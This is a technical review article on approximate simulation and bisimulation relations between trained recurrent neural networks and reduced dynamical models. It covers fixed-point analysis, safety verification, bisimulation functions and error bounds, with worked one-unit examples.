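# Approximate bisimulation between trained recurrent networks and reduced dynamical models

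## Trained recurrent networks and their reduced models

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. Engineers use such networks to model and control machines, and neuroscientists use them as models of brain circuits. Training produces a large set of coupled equations that performs the task well, but nobody designed those equations, and training doesn't explain how they work. Researchers therefore look for a smaller system that behaves in the same way and that a person can understand. Approximate bisimulation, a notion from control theory, is a strict standard for sameness of behavior that requires each system to be able to match every transition of the other, with outputs that never differ by more than a stated amount.

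The network is a map F that takes the current state x and input u to the next state, x⁺ = F(x, u). A readout matrix C turns the state into an output, y = Cx. In the simplest design, F multiplies the state and the input by weight matrices, adds the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function such as tanh to each component. A reduced model is a second map, z⁺ = G(z, u), that receives the same input and produces an output that can be compared with y. Whether G explains F depends on how close the two outputs stay, and for which states and inputs.

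### Fixed points and slow points

Most work on reduced models begins with fixed points. A fixed point is a state x* that the network maps to itself under a constant input, so that F(x*, u) = x*. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, introduced the usual way of finding them, which is to minimize

q(x) = ½‖F(x, u) − x‖²

over x while u stays constant. The quantity q is half the squared length of the step that the network takes from x, and it equals zero exactly at a fixed point. (Sussillo and Barak worked in continuous time, where the velocity takes the place of the step, and noted that the method carries over to discrete networks without difficulty.)

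Sussillo and Barak ran the trained network on its task, recorded its states, and minimized q starting from a random sample of them. Minimizing q can find saddles, which attract along some directions and repel along others, while running the network forward leads only to attracting fixed points. Because q has many local minima, the search needs many starting points. In a memory network of 1,000 units, 600 recorded states led to 26 distinct fixed points, though the procedure doesn't guarantee that there are no others. The fixed points also depend on the input. In a network they trained to generate sine waves, each of 51 constant inputs produced a fixed point that did not exist without that input.

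Near a fixed point, the network is almost linear. The Jacobian J is the matrix of partial derivatives of F with respect to the state, evaluated at x*. A small displacement δ from x* becomes roughly Jδ after one step and J²δ after two. Along an eigenvector of J, a direction that J only stretches or shrinks, each step multiplies the displacement by the corresponding eigenvalue μ. The displacement decays if |μ| is below 1 and grows if |μ| is above 1. It changes by a factor of e, about 2.7, every τ = |1/ln|μ|| steps, so if μ is just below 1, the displacement persists for many steps.

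As an example, take the one-unit network x⁺ = tanh(2x + u), whose output is its state. For u = 0 it has three fixed points, at 0 and at roughly ±0.96. The Jacobian is the slope of the update map F. At 0 the slope is 2, so nearby states move away. At the two outer points it is about 0.17, so nearby states approach them within a few steps. Every positive initial state converges to the fixed point near 0.96, and every negative one to the fixed point near −0.96.

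A slow point is a state that the network nearly maps to itself, so q is small but not zero. If u rises to 0.54 in the one-unit network, the two lower fixed points merge and vanish. Near −0.71, where they met, the state moves by less than 0.004 per step, and a trajectory from below needs dozens of steps to get past. The slope of F at the slowest spot is exactly 1 because, away from a fixed point, q can have a local minimum only where J has an eigenvalue of 1. Sussillo and Barak argued that slow points deserve the same attention as fixed points, since few real tasks require unlimited memory and a state that hardly moves during a trial can serve the same purpose as one that never moves.

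A line attractor is a continuous curve of fixed points or, in practice, very slow points. The state moves towards the curve from the sides and then stays in place. At each point on the curve, one eigenvalue is close to 1 and the others are smaller in magnitude. Position along the curve can therefore store a quantity, such as a running total.

### A line attractor in a sentiment network

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, found this structure in networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. Much larger models of other designs now do such work, but the study still illustrates the whole method well. Its main example was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent design in which gates control what the state keeps. The network processed Yelp reviews one token,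 roughly one word, at a time.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues set the input to zero, started the minimization from states sampled from the network's activity, and kept the points where the squared step, divided by the number of units, fell below 10⁻⁸. This left about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a curve whose main direction matched the readout. When started from any of the sampled states without input, the network almost stopped changing within a few steps.

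The eigenvalues then gave the length of the network's memory. Nearly all directions decayed fast, but the slowest had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens and the next two about 100. An average review was about 175 words long. By the formula for τ, a direction with a time constant of 1,000 still has about 84% of the first word's effect at the end of such a review, and one with a time constant of 100 has about 17%. The slowest direction ran along the curve of fixed points. Words like "amazing" pushed the state one way along it, words like "horrible" pushed it the other way, and neutral words hardly moved it, so on this account the network counts positive and negative words.

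Maheswaranathan and colleagues acknowledged that this account is incomplete. A counter ignores word order, but the LSTM classified 95.05% of the Yelp test reviews correctly, against 93.37% for a simple classifier that uses only which words occur. The LSTM had no such advantage on IMDB film reviews. They suspected a further mechanism for negations such as "not bad". The linearized dynamics also followed the network closely for only one step at a time, because small errors built up over a review.

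Fixed-point analysis remains in wide use. In *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) survey it as an established line of work and conclude that trained recurrent networks settle into a few kinds of structure: point attractors, line attractors and slow manifolds (surfaces of slow points). They also conclude that networks with very different weights share the same arrangement of fixed points when they learn the same task. In neuroscience, Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026), in *The geometry of cognition*, treat trained networks as a source of candidate mechanisms to compare with recordings. In one of their examples, a network learned to produce time intervals, and its input set the first and last fixed points and how fast the network's state moved between them.

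### Kinds of reduced model

Besides fixed points, a reduced model needs a rule for getting from one state to the next. The simplest is a local linearization, which replaces F near one fixed point with the linear rule defined by F's derivatives there. A switching linear model has several linear rules and selects one at each step. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, trained such a model together with the network it was meant to explain, and added a small auxiliary network that picks the point around which to linearize.

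Other researchers build the simplicity into the network. A piecewise-linear network divides its state space into regions, and within each region its dynamics are exactly affine (linear plus a constant). In a low-rank network, the recurrent weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, which confines the activity to a few dimensions however many units there are. Kong, Deng and colleagues (2026) note in *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* that researchers can also derive the fixed points of low-rank networks analytically.

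A finite transition graph is the coarsest of these models because it keeps only regions and the moves between them. In *From Redundancy to Minimality*, Tamura and Tanaka (2026) build such a graph from a trained piecewise-linear network. They draw a node for each region that the generated trajectories visit and an arrow for each crossing they observe. They use the graph because fixed-point analysis is local and does not describe how a network passes from one local regime to another.

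### Sampled fit and guarantees

Researchers usually judge a reduced model by how well it follows the network on trajectories held out from fitting. Smith and colleagues, for instance, divided the distance between the network's state and the reduced model's state by the size of the network's state, averaged this relative error over all time steps of a held-out batch of trials, and repeated the experiment from ten random initializations. This average is a reasonable measure of typical agreement, but it can be small while the error at some state is large, and held-out trials normally come from the same source as the training trials. A transition graph built from trajectories has the same weakness, because it omits any region that no trajectory visited.

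The one-unit network shows how badly this can go. With u = 0 again, linearizing the network at its upper fixed point gives the reduced model z⁺ = 0.96 + 0.17(z − 0.96). On trajectories that start between 0.8 and 1, the network and the model agree to within about 0.01 at every step, and holding out more trajectories from that range would only confirm the fit. When both start at −0.4, the model climbs to 0.96, but the network goes to −0.66, −0.87 and −0.94 before settling at −0.96. If outputs below −0.9 are dangerous, analyzing the model would not reveal that the network reaches them.

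The one-step error d is the largest difference that a single update of the reduced model can introduce, over all allowed states and inputs. In the example, d is about 0.01 if the allowed states run from 0.8 to 1, and about 1.4 if they run from −0.4 to 1. The model is the same in both cases, so a statement about its accuracy means little unless it specifies the states it covers. One can plot the whole range for a single unit, but for 100 units, even a grid with two values per unit has 2¹⁰⁰ points, and sampling can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

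Theory gives some support for linearization, but less than a safety check needs. Smith and colleagues cite the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which states that a system behaves qualitatively like its linearization near a hyperbolic fixed point. For a map, this is a fixed point where no eigenvalue has size exactly 1. The theorem gives no bound on the size of the neighbourhood or on how far apart the outputs may drift within it. It also does not apply to an exact line attractor, where one eigenvalue is 1. Smith and colleagues write that there are "no guarantees concerning the success of this approach" and justify it by the insight it has given in practice.

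A guarantee starts from a different kind of statement. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, describes formal verification as writing down both the system and the requirement in mathematical form and then determining by algorithm whether the one meets the other. For a recurrent network and a safety requirement, the statement needs these sets:

- The state set contains the states for which the claim is to hold, and the initial set is the part of it where the network may start.
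- The input set contains every input that may arrive at any step.
- The unsafe set contains the outputs that must never occur.

The network is safe if it never produces an unsafe output when started from any state in the initial set and given any sequence of inputs from the input set. Testing individual trajectories can refute this claim by finding a counterexample, but cannot prove it, however many are tested.

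To prove it, one can compute the reachable set, which contains every state the network can reach from the initial set. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) computes this set exactly for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative input and pass positive input through unchanged. Each ReLU unit that may be on for some states in the set and off for others adds a binary variable to the description, so the number of variables grows over layers and time steps. Zhang and Xu therefore cap this number and use a looser convex description for the remaining units.

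The result is then an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and possibly others that the network never reaches. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) classes such computations as sound but incomplete. If no state in the over-approximation gives an unsafe output, the network is safe. If some state does, the network may still be safe, because it may never reach that state. Zhang and Xu point out that in earlier methods based on smaller over-approximating networks, over-approximation errors could accumulate until the check was inconclusive.

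A reduced model could greatly reduce the computation such checks need, provided it offers the same kind of coverage. A sound abstraction is a simpler model that reproduces every behaviour of the network on a stated set of states and inputs, to within a stated error ε, called the precision. If the model's outputs stay more than ε away from the unsafe set, the network's outputs also stay outside it. Because ε must bound the worst-case error over the whole set and at every later step, it cannot be inferred from a small average error on held-out trials.

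## Approximate simulation and bisimulation relations

A bound on the error at every later step is a claim about infinitely many trajectories. Concurrency theory, the study of programs running side by side, has a way to prove such claims one step at a time. One pairs states of the first system with states of the second and checks that, whatever happens next, each pair leads to another pair. Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, extended this technique to systems whose numerical outputs agree only approximately.

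### Transition systems and exact relations

The technique applies to any transition system, which has four parts:

- a set of states, some of which are initial states;
- a set of inputs, which much of the literature calls labels;
- a transition relation, which lists the possible next states for each state and input;
- an output map, which assigns an output to each state.

The sets may be finite or infinite, so a trained network and a graph with ten nodes both qualify. The network has states X, initial states X₀ ⊆ X, and output Cx, and its only transition from x under input u leads to F(x, u). The reduced model has states Z, initial states Z₀, the same inputs, and an output h(z) that one can compare with Cx.

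Girard and Pappas call a system deterministic if it has a single initial state and at most one next state for each state and input. The network has one next state by construction, but the reduced model may have several, for example when two arrows leave the same node of a region graph under the same input.

An output trajectory is the sequence of outputs a system produces when it runs, together with the inputs that drove the system. An output is reachable if it occurs on some output trajectory.

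G exactly simulates F if there is a relation R, a set of pairs (x, z), with three properties. The two states in each pair have the same output. Whenever F moves from x to x′ under some input, G can move from z under that input to a state z′ such that (x′, z′) is also in R. R pairs every initial state of F with some initial state of G. A bisimulation is a single relation with these properties in both directions. If G simulates F, every output trajectory of F is also one of G. Girard and Pappas note that, for finite systems, checking that a relation is a simulation takes polynomial time and is much easier than comparing the two sets of trajectories directly.

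Exact relations suit programs whose outputs are symbols. They are of little use for a network with real-valued outputs, since even a difference in the tenth decimal place breaks them.

### Allowing an error of ε

The approximate versions replace equal outputs with outputs at most ε apart. G approximately simulates F with precision ε if some relation R between X and Z meets these conditions:

1. For every pair (x, z) in R, ‖Cx − h(z)‖ ≤ ε.
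2. For every pair (x, z) in R and every allowed input u, G has a next state z′ from z under u such that (F(x, u), z′) is in R.
3. For every x₀ in X₀ there is a z₀ in Z₀ such that (x₀, z₀) is in R.

If G has only one next state, condition 2 becomes (F(x, u), G(z, u)) ∈ R. For an approximate bisimulation, R must also meet the reverse conditions: for every next state z′ of G from z under u, (F(x, u), z′) is in R, and every z₀ in Z₀ is related by R to some x₀ in X₀. With ε = 0, these become the exact relations. *Dynamic Quantization based Symbolic Abstractions for Nonlinear Control Systems* (2020) states the transition conditions in the same form, for each input.

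The one-unit network x⁺ = tanh(2x) and its linearization at the upper fixed point, z⁺ = 0.96 + 0.17(z − 0.96), make a small test case. Both have states from 0.8 to 1 and start at the same value, and R contains every pair of states that differ by at most 0.012. The outputs are the states themselves, so condition 1 holds with ε = 0.012. In one step, the linearization adds an error of at most d, which is just under 0.01 on this range, and the old difference shrinks by a factor of 0.17 to at most about 0.002, so the new difference stays below 0.012. Both maps also send the range from 0.8 to 1 into itself, so the new pair is in R and condition 2 holds.

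This calculation covers every starting value in the range and every later step. It fails, as it should, for the earlier starting pair at −0.4. The two systems settle at opposite fixed points from that pair, so no relation with ε below about 1.9 can contain it.

Girard, Julius and Pappas (2008) give the general argument, an induction, in *Approximate Simulation Relations for Hybrid Systems*. For any trajectory of F, condition 3 supplies a partner for the initial state, condition 2 supplies one for each later state in turn under the same inputs, and condition 1 keeps the outputs within ε at every step. The argument holds for trajectories of any length. For finite systems, one can find R by starting with all pairs of states whose outputs are within ε and repeatedly deleting those with an unmatched move. For networks, R is usually obtained from a bisimulation function.

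### Which system must simulate which

Proving the network safe requires that the reduced model G simulate the network, so that every output the network can reach is within ε of an output G can reach. If G cannot reach any output within ε of an unsafe one, the network cannot reach an unsafe output, because G would then be able to reach an output within ε of it. Girard and colleagues use this argument to check a complicated system using a simpler one.

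For example, let the unsafe outputs be those from 1 upward and let ε = 0.1, so that the enlarged unsafe set starts at 0.9. If the largest output that G can reach is 0.85, the network's outputs never exceed 0.95, so it is safe. If G can reach 0.95, the network's outputs might be as high as 1.05, so this check can't determine whether the network is safe.

In the reverse direction, the network simulates G, so for every output G can reach, the network can reach one within ε. This only limits false alarms. If G reaches 1.15, the network reaches at least 1.05, so the alarm is correct. The reverse direction can't prove safety, because the network may have behaviors with no counterpart in G. The graphs of Tamura and Tanaka can't prove safety either, because they omit any crossing that no trajectory made. An approximate bisimulation supports both arguments, and in the example, safety is undecided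 only if G's largest output is between 0.9 and 1.1.

Papers differ in how they describe the direction of a simulation relation. Belamfedel Alaoui, Saharsh and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Interconnected Systems*, write that one system "is simulated by" another where Girard and Pappas would write that the first simulates the second. The safest way to determine the direction is to check which system's moves come after "for every" in the condition itself.

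Girard and Pappas tried the safety argument on a linear system with 100 state variables. Its state could grow along 6 directions and decayed along the other 94. Their first reduced model kept only the 6 growing directions, and its reachable outputs came too close to the unsafe set, given the error bound, to establish whether the full system was safe. A second model kept 10 dimensions and proved the full system safe. On a 700 MHz computer, computing the reachable outputs took 51 seconds for the full system and about 4 seconds for the 10-dimensional model, including the time needed to bound the error. Girard and Pappas remark that the coarser model might have been enough if the full system had stayed farther from the unsafe set. How much a model can be reduced therefore depends on the system's safety margin as well as its dynamics.

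### Four distances between systems

Instead of fixing ε in advance, one can ask for the smallest ε that works. Girard and Pappas define several distances in this way:

| Distance from F to G | Smallest ε such that |
|---|---|
| Reachable sets | every reachable output of F has a reachable output of G within ε |
| Trajectories | every output trajectory of F has one of G, under the same inputs, that stays within ε at every step |
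| Simulation | G approximately simulates F with precision ε |
| Bisimulation | F and G are approximately bisimilar with precision ε |

Each distance is at most as large as the one below it, so an upper bound on the bisimulation distance also bounds the other three. The first three depend on direction, but the first two also have symmetric versions, which take the larger of the two directed values.

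A safety check needs only the distance between reachable sets. But this distance is the hardest to compute directly, because it depends on the network's reachable outputs, which the reduced model was supposed to spare us from computing. It also ignores timing. A system that outputs 0, 1, 0, 1 has the same reachable outputs as one that outputs 1, 0, 1, 0, but their trajectories are a distance of 1 apart. The trajectory distance takes timing into account but is still hard to compute. Girard (2013) explains in *Symbolic Control of Incrementally Stable Systems* that choosing the best match for a trajectory may require knowing the whole trajectory. Simulation and bisimulation avoid this by matching one transition at a time.

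Matching step by step can loosen the bound, as a small example of Girard's shows. One system outputs 0, then 1, then either 2 or 4. A second system branches one step earlier, with two states that output 1, one leading only to 2 and the other only to 4. The two systems have the same output trajectories, so their trajectory distance is 0. But after the second system enters the state that leads to 2, the first can still go to 4, so their bisimulation distance is 2. A third system that always outputs 0, 1, 3 is at a bisimulation distance of only 1 from the first, even though its last output never matches the first system's. A large bisimulation distance is therefore weak evidence that two nondeterministic systems behave differently.

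All these comparisons measure the distance between two trajectories at the step where they differ most. Other trajectory distances are possible, and *The Quantitative Linear-Time–Branching-Time Spectrum* (Fahrenberg and Legay, 2014) constructs a similar family of system distances from any given trajectory distance. For safety, the largest difference is the right choice because a single unsafe output is a failure.

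### When both systems are deterministic

Early commitment isn't a problem when both systems are deterministic, and Girard and Pappas proved that the trajectory, simulation and bisimulation distances are then all equal. To see why, suppose that the outputs of F and G stay within ε under every input sequence. Let R be the set of all pairs (x, z) that the two systems reach at the same time when run from their initial states on the same inputs. Every pair in R meets condition 1 by assumption. Applying one more input to both systems leads to another pair in R, so condition 2 holds. Its reverse also holds because each system has only one possible next state for each input. R is therefore an approximate bisimulation.

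For a deterministic network and a deterministic reduced model, approximate bisimulation amounts only to closeness of outputs under every allowed input sequence. The relation is useful because one can prove this closeness by checking single steps.

The result requires a single initial state because a relation must fix the pairing of initial states before any inputs arrive. If the network may start anywhere in X₀ and the model anywhere in Z₀, the best model state to pair with a given x₀ may depend on those later inputs. In practice, one chooses a pairing rule, such as projecting x₀ onto the reduced coordinates, and the result then applies to each starting pair separately.

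Closeness of outputs is also a weaker property than many explanations of networks suggest. Adding a hundred units that never influence the readout produces a network exactly bisimilar to the original, though its internal activity may be quite different. The relation also does not preserve detail finer than ε. Suppose a network has three fixed points within 0.01 of 0 and its state always stays in that range, while the reduced model stays at its single fixed point, 0. If the outputs are the states, the two are approximately bisimilar with precision 0.01, even though they have different numbers of fixed points. A claim about internal variables, such as position along a line attractor, requires including those variables in the output y and proving the bound for them too.

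de Alfaro, Faella and Stoelinga (2009), in *Linear and Branching System Metrics*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that trajectory distances and step-by-step distances differ even for deterministic systems. They work with a different kind of system. Fahrenberg and Legay, in *Generalized Quantitative Analysis of Metric Transition Systems*, describe essentially the same setting as one with values attached to states and no input labels. A deterministic system of that kind must still be able to branch, or the two distances would agree trivially, and so the choice of a matching move can still go wrong. The network and its reduced model receive the same input at each step, so the result of Girard and Pappas applies to them.

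### Reduced models with several possible moves

Simulation is distinct from bisimulation when G is nondeterministic. Adding an unknown disturbance w to the linearized one-unit model gives z⁺ = 0.96 + 0.17(z − 0.96) + w, where w may take any value between −0.01 and 0.01 at each step. The linearization error is smaller than 0.01 on the range from 0.8 to 1. When the new model and the network are in the same state in this range, the model can therefore match the network's next state exactly if w equals that error, so it simulates the network with ε = 0.

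The network does not simulate the model in return with that precision. If w is −0.01 at every step, the model settles about 0.012 below the network's fixed point. The error is now accounted for by extra behaviors of G instead of by ε, so a safety check on G has to consider every possible sequence of disturbances. A region graph involves a similar tradeoff. It may contain paths that the network never takes, but it still supports a safety proof if it covers every path the network can take.

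If only G is deterministic, the deterministic result still holds in one direction, with the simulation distance from F to G equal to the trajectory distance. If G is nondeterministic, it can fail to simulate the network even though it has a matching trajectory for every input sequence. This happens when G must choose between two states before the next input arrives and each state suits only one of the possible inputs.

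Two systems can also approximately simulate each other without there being an approximate bisimulation of the same precision between them. A bisimulation uses one relation for both directions, whereas the two simulations may use different ones. *ε-Distance via Lévy-Prokhorov Lifting* (2025) points this out for probabilistic systems. Proving a simulation in each direction is still enough for both safety arguments above, ruling out danger and confirming it.

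*Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems* (2007) shows that some continuous systems have finite models that are approximately bisimilar to them, not just related by one-way simulation, provided the systems satisfy a stability condition.

### Chains of models and differing inputs

Researchers often simplify a network in stages, for instance by replacing it with a low-rank network and then replacing that with a piecewise-linear model, and the precisions of the stages add up. If G₁ approximately simulates F with precision 0.03, and G₂ approximately simulates G₁ with precision 0.07, then G₂ approximately simulates F with precision 0.1. The relation between F and G₂ contains every pair (x, z₂) for which some state z₁ of G₁ is related to both. By the triangle inequality, the outputs of x and z₂ differ by at most the sum of the two precisions. G₁ can match each move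 of F, and G₂ can match that move of G₁, so G₂ can match each move of F.

The sum is only an upper bound, since errors from the two stages may partly cancel, but no smaller bound holds in general. Zhang and Zhu (2012), in *A Modal Characterization of Alternating Approximate Bisimilarity*, give an example with three states that never change. The outputs of the first and second are 1 apart, as are those of the second and third, so each of these pairs is approximately bisimilar with precision 1, but the outputs of the first and third are 2 apart. Approximate bisimilarity with a fixed ε is therefore not an equivalence relation, and the last model in a long series of good approximations can be a poor approximation of the first.

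The relations above assume that both systems receive identical inputs. Julius, D'Innocenzo and colleagues (2009), in *Approximate equivalence and synchronization of metric transition systems*, relaxed this by also defining a distance between inputs. If F moves under u, G may respond under any input within a tolerance μ of u. They had in mind systems that communicate over digital networks, where delays and rounding make exact agreement unrealistic. *Formally Verified C Code Generation from Hybrid Communicating Sequential Processes* (2024) used a version with one tolerance for time and another for values.

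In the comparison by Belamfedel Alaoui and colleagues, the definition reduces to that of Girard and Pappas when μ = 0, and covers an older version in which G may respond with any input when μ = ∞. Chaining such relations adds up their input tolerances, just as it adds up their output precisions.

A positive μ would suit a reduced model that accepts only rounded inputs. If the accepted values are 0.02 apart, every network input lies within 0.01 of one of them, and a relation with μ = 0.01 may hold even though G receives only the rounded value. The safety argument still works, because Julius and colleagues proved that reachable outputs stay within ε of each other for any input tolerance. As μ grows, however, G predicts less about how the network responds to a particular input. For continuous-time systems whose labels are durations, they showed that a relation with unlimited tolerance guarantees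 only that the reachable outputs are close.

Designing a controller requires another variant, alternating simulation. For every input to the reduced model, the real system must have an input such that every next state it could reach has a matching next state in the model. Belamfedel Alaoui and colleagues recommend alternating simulation for building controllers and ordinary simulation for verification.

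### Properties beyond safety

An approximate simulation matches whole trajectories step by step, so it can transfer requirements other than safety. Temporal logic is a formal language for requirements on how outputs change over time. It combines statements about the current output with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Safety is an "always" requirement. A network might also be required to eventually raise its output above 0.5, or to keep it low until a certain signal arrives.

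In *Temporal Logic Motion Planning for Dynamic Robots*, Fainekos, Girard and colleagues derive a stricter formula from the original one and the precision ε. If a trajectory of the simple model satisfies the stricter formula, every trajectory that stays within ε of it satisfies the original. In effect, regions to avoid grow by ε and regions to reach shrink by ε. With ε = 0.1, showing that G's output eventually exceeds 0.6 proves that the network's output eventually exceeds 0.5. But if the network's output has to enter the interval from 0.4 to 0.55, shrinking that interval by 0.1 at each end leaves nothing, so no check on G can prove the requirement at that precision.

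Their application was a robot that had to visit several areas in order and then return while avoiding two of them. They planned its path with a simple model that ignores acceleration, and proved that the real dynamics could follow any such path to within a fixed error. The detailed system therefore simulated the simple one, whereas a safety proof for a network needs the simple system to simulate the detailed one. The planner chooses the robot's path, so the robot only has to be able to follow it, but nobody chooses the network's inputs in a safety proof, so G has to cover all of them.

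The direction of simulation needed depends on the formula. A requirement on every trajectory transfers from G to the network if G simulates the network. A claim that the network can do something, such as return its output to zero under some input sequence, requires the network to simulate G, because a nondeterministic G might reach zero along a path that the network doesn't have. Formulas that mix the two kinds of claim require a bisimulation. Zhang and Zhu study such a logic for control systems with disturbances, and give a rule that turns a specification satisfied by the finite model into a looser one for the original system. Fainekos and Pappas, in *MTL Robust Testing and Verification for LPV Systems*, combine approximate bisimulation with a numerical measure of how robustly a trajectory satisfies a formula, and apply both to requirements with explicit time limits.

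## Bisimulation functions and how they are computed

An approximate bisimulation between a network and a reduced model usually contains infinitely many pairs of states, so nobody can list them. A bisimulation function V describes the relation by a formula. For each pair (x, z), V(x, z) is an upper bound on the difference between the two systems' outputs, now and at every later step. Girard and Pappas introduced these functions as a practical way to bound the distances between systems.

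### Definition and level sets

For a deterministic network and a deterministic reduced model, V is a bisimulation function if it meets two conditions for every pair (x, z) and every allowed input u:

1. V(x, z) ≥ ‖Cx − h(z)‖
2. V(F(x, u), G(z, u)) ≤ V(x, z)

For any fixed ε, the level set of V, which contains every pair with V(x, z) ≤ ε, is an approximate bisimulation with precision ε. By condition 1, the outputs of any pair in the set differ by at most ε. By condition 2, V is still at most ε after any input, so the next pair is also in the set. This covers the moves of both systems because each has only one next state for a given input. The level set for ε = 0 is an exact bisimulation.

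If the systems have several possible next states, condition 2 requires that for every transition of either system, the other has a transition under the same input that leaves V no larger than before. A simulation function requires this only for the network's transitions, which is enough for a safety proof.

If we pair each initial state of either system with the initial state of the other that minimizes V, the largest value of V among these pairs is a valid precision ε for the two systems as a whole.

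Many functions can meet the conditions for the same two systems. The smallest gives each pair of states the largest output difference that any input sequence can produce from it. Girard and Pappas compute this function by starting with the current output difference at each pair and updating it in rounds. Each round raises a pair's value to the largest value among the pairs it can reach in one step, if that is larger. The procedure ends after finitely many rounds for finite systems but may never end for a network. In practice, one looks for a larger function with a simple formula and accepts a larger ε.

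### Comparison with Lyapunov functions

Condition 2 comes from stability theory. A Lyapunov function assigns each state of a single system a number that is zero at an equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and never increases as the system moves. The state therefore stays in the region where the function is no greater than its starting value, so one can prove stability without solving the system's equations.

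Like a Lyapunov function, a bisimulation function V traps states in a region, but that region limits only the difference between the two systems' outputs. The states of both systems can grow without limit while V stays at zero. V is also usually zero on a large set of pairs, such as all pairs in which the two states correspond exactly, whereas a Lyapunov function is zero only at the equilibrium.

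Girard and Pappas, in *Approximate Bisimulations for Constrained Linear Systems* (2005), also compare bisimulation functions with robust control Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to design controllers that withstand disturbances. The conditions on a bisimulation function are easier to satisfy because each system's reply can be chosen after the other's move is known, whereas a robust controller must act without knowledge of the disturbance.

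### Allowing an error at every step

Condition 2 is too strict for most reduced models of a network. Wherever V is zero, the outputs must agree now and forever, and a model that makes a small error at each update can't achieve that. The relaxed condition is

V(F(x, u), G(z, u)) ≤ λV(x, z) + d,

with λ at least 0 and below 1. Let V₀, V₁, V₂ and so on be the values of V along two trajectories with the same inputs. Applying the inequality k times gives

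V_k ≤ λᵏV₀ + d(1 + λ + … + λᵏ⁻¹) = λᵏV₀ + (1 − λᵏ) · d/(1 − λ).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of V₀ and d/(1 − λ), with weights λᵏ and 1 − λᵏ. An average can't exceed the larger of the numbers that go into it, so at every step

V_k ≤ max(V₀, d/(1 − λ)).

The initial difference fades, leaving only d/(1 − λ) in the long run. If V also satisfies condition 1, then max(V, d/(1 − λ)) satisfies both original conditions. Every level set of V with ε ≥ d/(1 − λ) is therefore an approximate bisimulation.

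For a network, λ and d have a direct meaning. Suppose that a matrix P turns each state z of the reduced model into a full network state Pz, and that the model's output is CPz. Let V(x, z) = ‖x − Pz‖, and assume that the readout C doesn't enlarge distances (if it does, one multiplies V and d by its norm). By the triangle inequality,

‖F(x, u) − P G(z, u)‖ ≤ ‖F(x, u) − F(Pz, u)‖ + ‖F(Pz, u) − P G(z, u)‖.

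The first term on the right compares two states of the same network under the same input. If the network contracts with rate λ, this term is at most λV. The second term is the error that one update of the reduced model introduces, and d is its largest value over all allowed z and u. In this derivation, λ depends only on the network, while d also depends on the reduced model.

The bound can use the reduced model's contraction instead of the network's. The earlier bound of 0.012 for the one-unit network and its linearization used the linearization's slope. The network's own slope reaches 0.30 on the range from 0.8 to 1, which gives a slightly worse bound of 0.014. Both calculations require that neither system leaves this range. If a trajectory can reach states where λ or d is larger, the bound no longer holds from that step on.

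The factor 1/(1 − λ) rises steeply as λ approaches 1:

| λ | 1/(1 − λ) | Long-run bound for d = 0.01 | Steps to halve an initial difference when d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | about 7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | about 69 |

For a network whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, a bound of 1 is half the range, which is usually too loose to settle a safety question. When λ is close to 1, the factor 1/(1 − λ) nearly equals the time constant τ = |1/ln λ|. If a difference persists for about 100 steps, the bound therefore multiplies the one-step error by about 100. At λ = 1 the recursion gives only V₀ + kd, which grows at every step.

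The bound is exact if the errors always push in the same direction, like the constant disturbance of −0.01 in the one-unit example. If the errors alternate in sign, they largely cancel. In one dimension, the size of the difference then settles at d/(1 + λ), which is about 0.005 for λ = 0.99 and d = 0.01, compared with a bound of 1. The bound has to cover the worst combination of signs because d measures only the size of the errors.

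Much of the literature works with squared distances. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, a survey by Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), uses a simulation function S that satisfies S⁺ < κS + ρ‖û‖², where û is the reduced model's input, and the final bound contains 1/(1 − κ). This form is compatible with the relaxed condition on V, since squaring that condition gives (V⁺)² ≤ λV² + d²/(1 − λ), and the long-run bound on V is again d/(1 − λ). For nonlinear systems known only through noisy data, *Data-Driven Model Order Reduction of Nonlinear Systems with Noisy Data* (2025) adds a non-negative constant to the definition.

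### Linear systems and matrix inequalities

For linear systems, finding V is a routine calculation. Let the network be x⁺ = Ax with output Cx, and the reduced model z⁺ = Âz with output Ĉz, both without inputs for now. Stack the two states into one vector s = (x, z). Let S be the block-diagonal matrix with blocks A and Â, so that s⁺ = Ss, and let D = [C −Ĉ], so that Ds is the output difference. For a quadratic candidate V(s) = √(sᵀMs), the two conditions become

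M ≥ DᵀD and SᵀMS ≤ M.

For symmetric matrices X and Y, X ≤ Y means that sᵀ(Y − X)s ≥ 0 for every vector s. Both conditions are linear in the unknown M, so one can search for M using semidefinite programming, a well-developed kind of convex optimization. Replacing the second condition with SᵀMS ≤ λ²M also gives a contraction rate.

If both systems are stable, a solution always exists. Define

M = DᵀD + SᵀDᵀDS + (S²)ᵀDᵀDS² + …

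The series converges because the powers of S shrink to zero. Its sum satisfies the Lyapunov equation M = DᵀD + SᵀMS, which implies both inequalities and can be solved directly with standard software. sᵀMs is the sum of the squared output differences over the current step and all later ones, so its square root is at least as large as the output difference at any of these steps. Girard and Pappas proved the corresponding result in continuous time, where the second condition is SᵀM + MS ≤ 0.

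It follows that any two stable linear systems without inputs, even unrelated ones, are approximately bisimilar with some finite precision, provided that their initial states are bounded and their outputs have the same dimension. The existence of V is therefore no evidence that a reduced model explains anything, and that evidence has to come from the size of ε.

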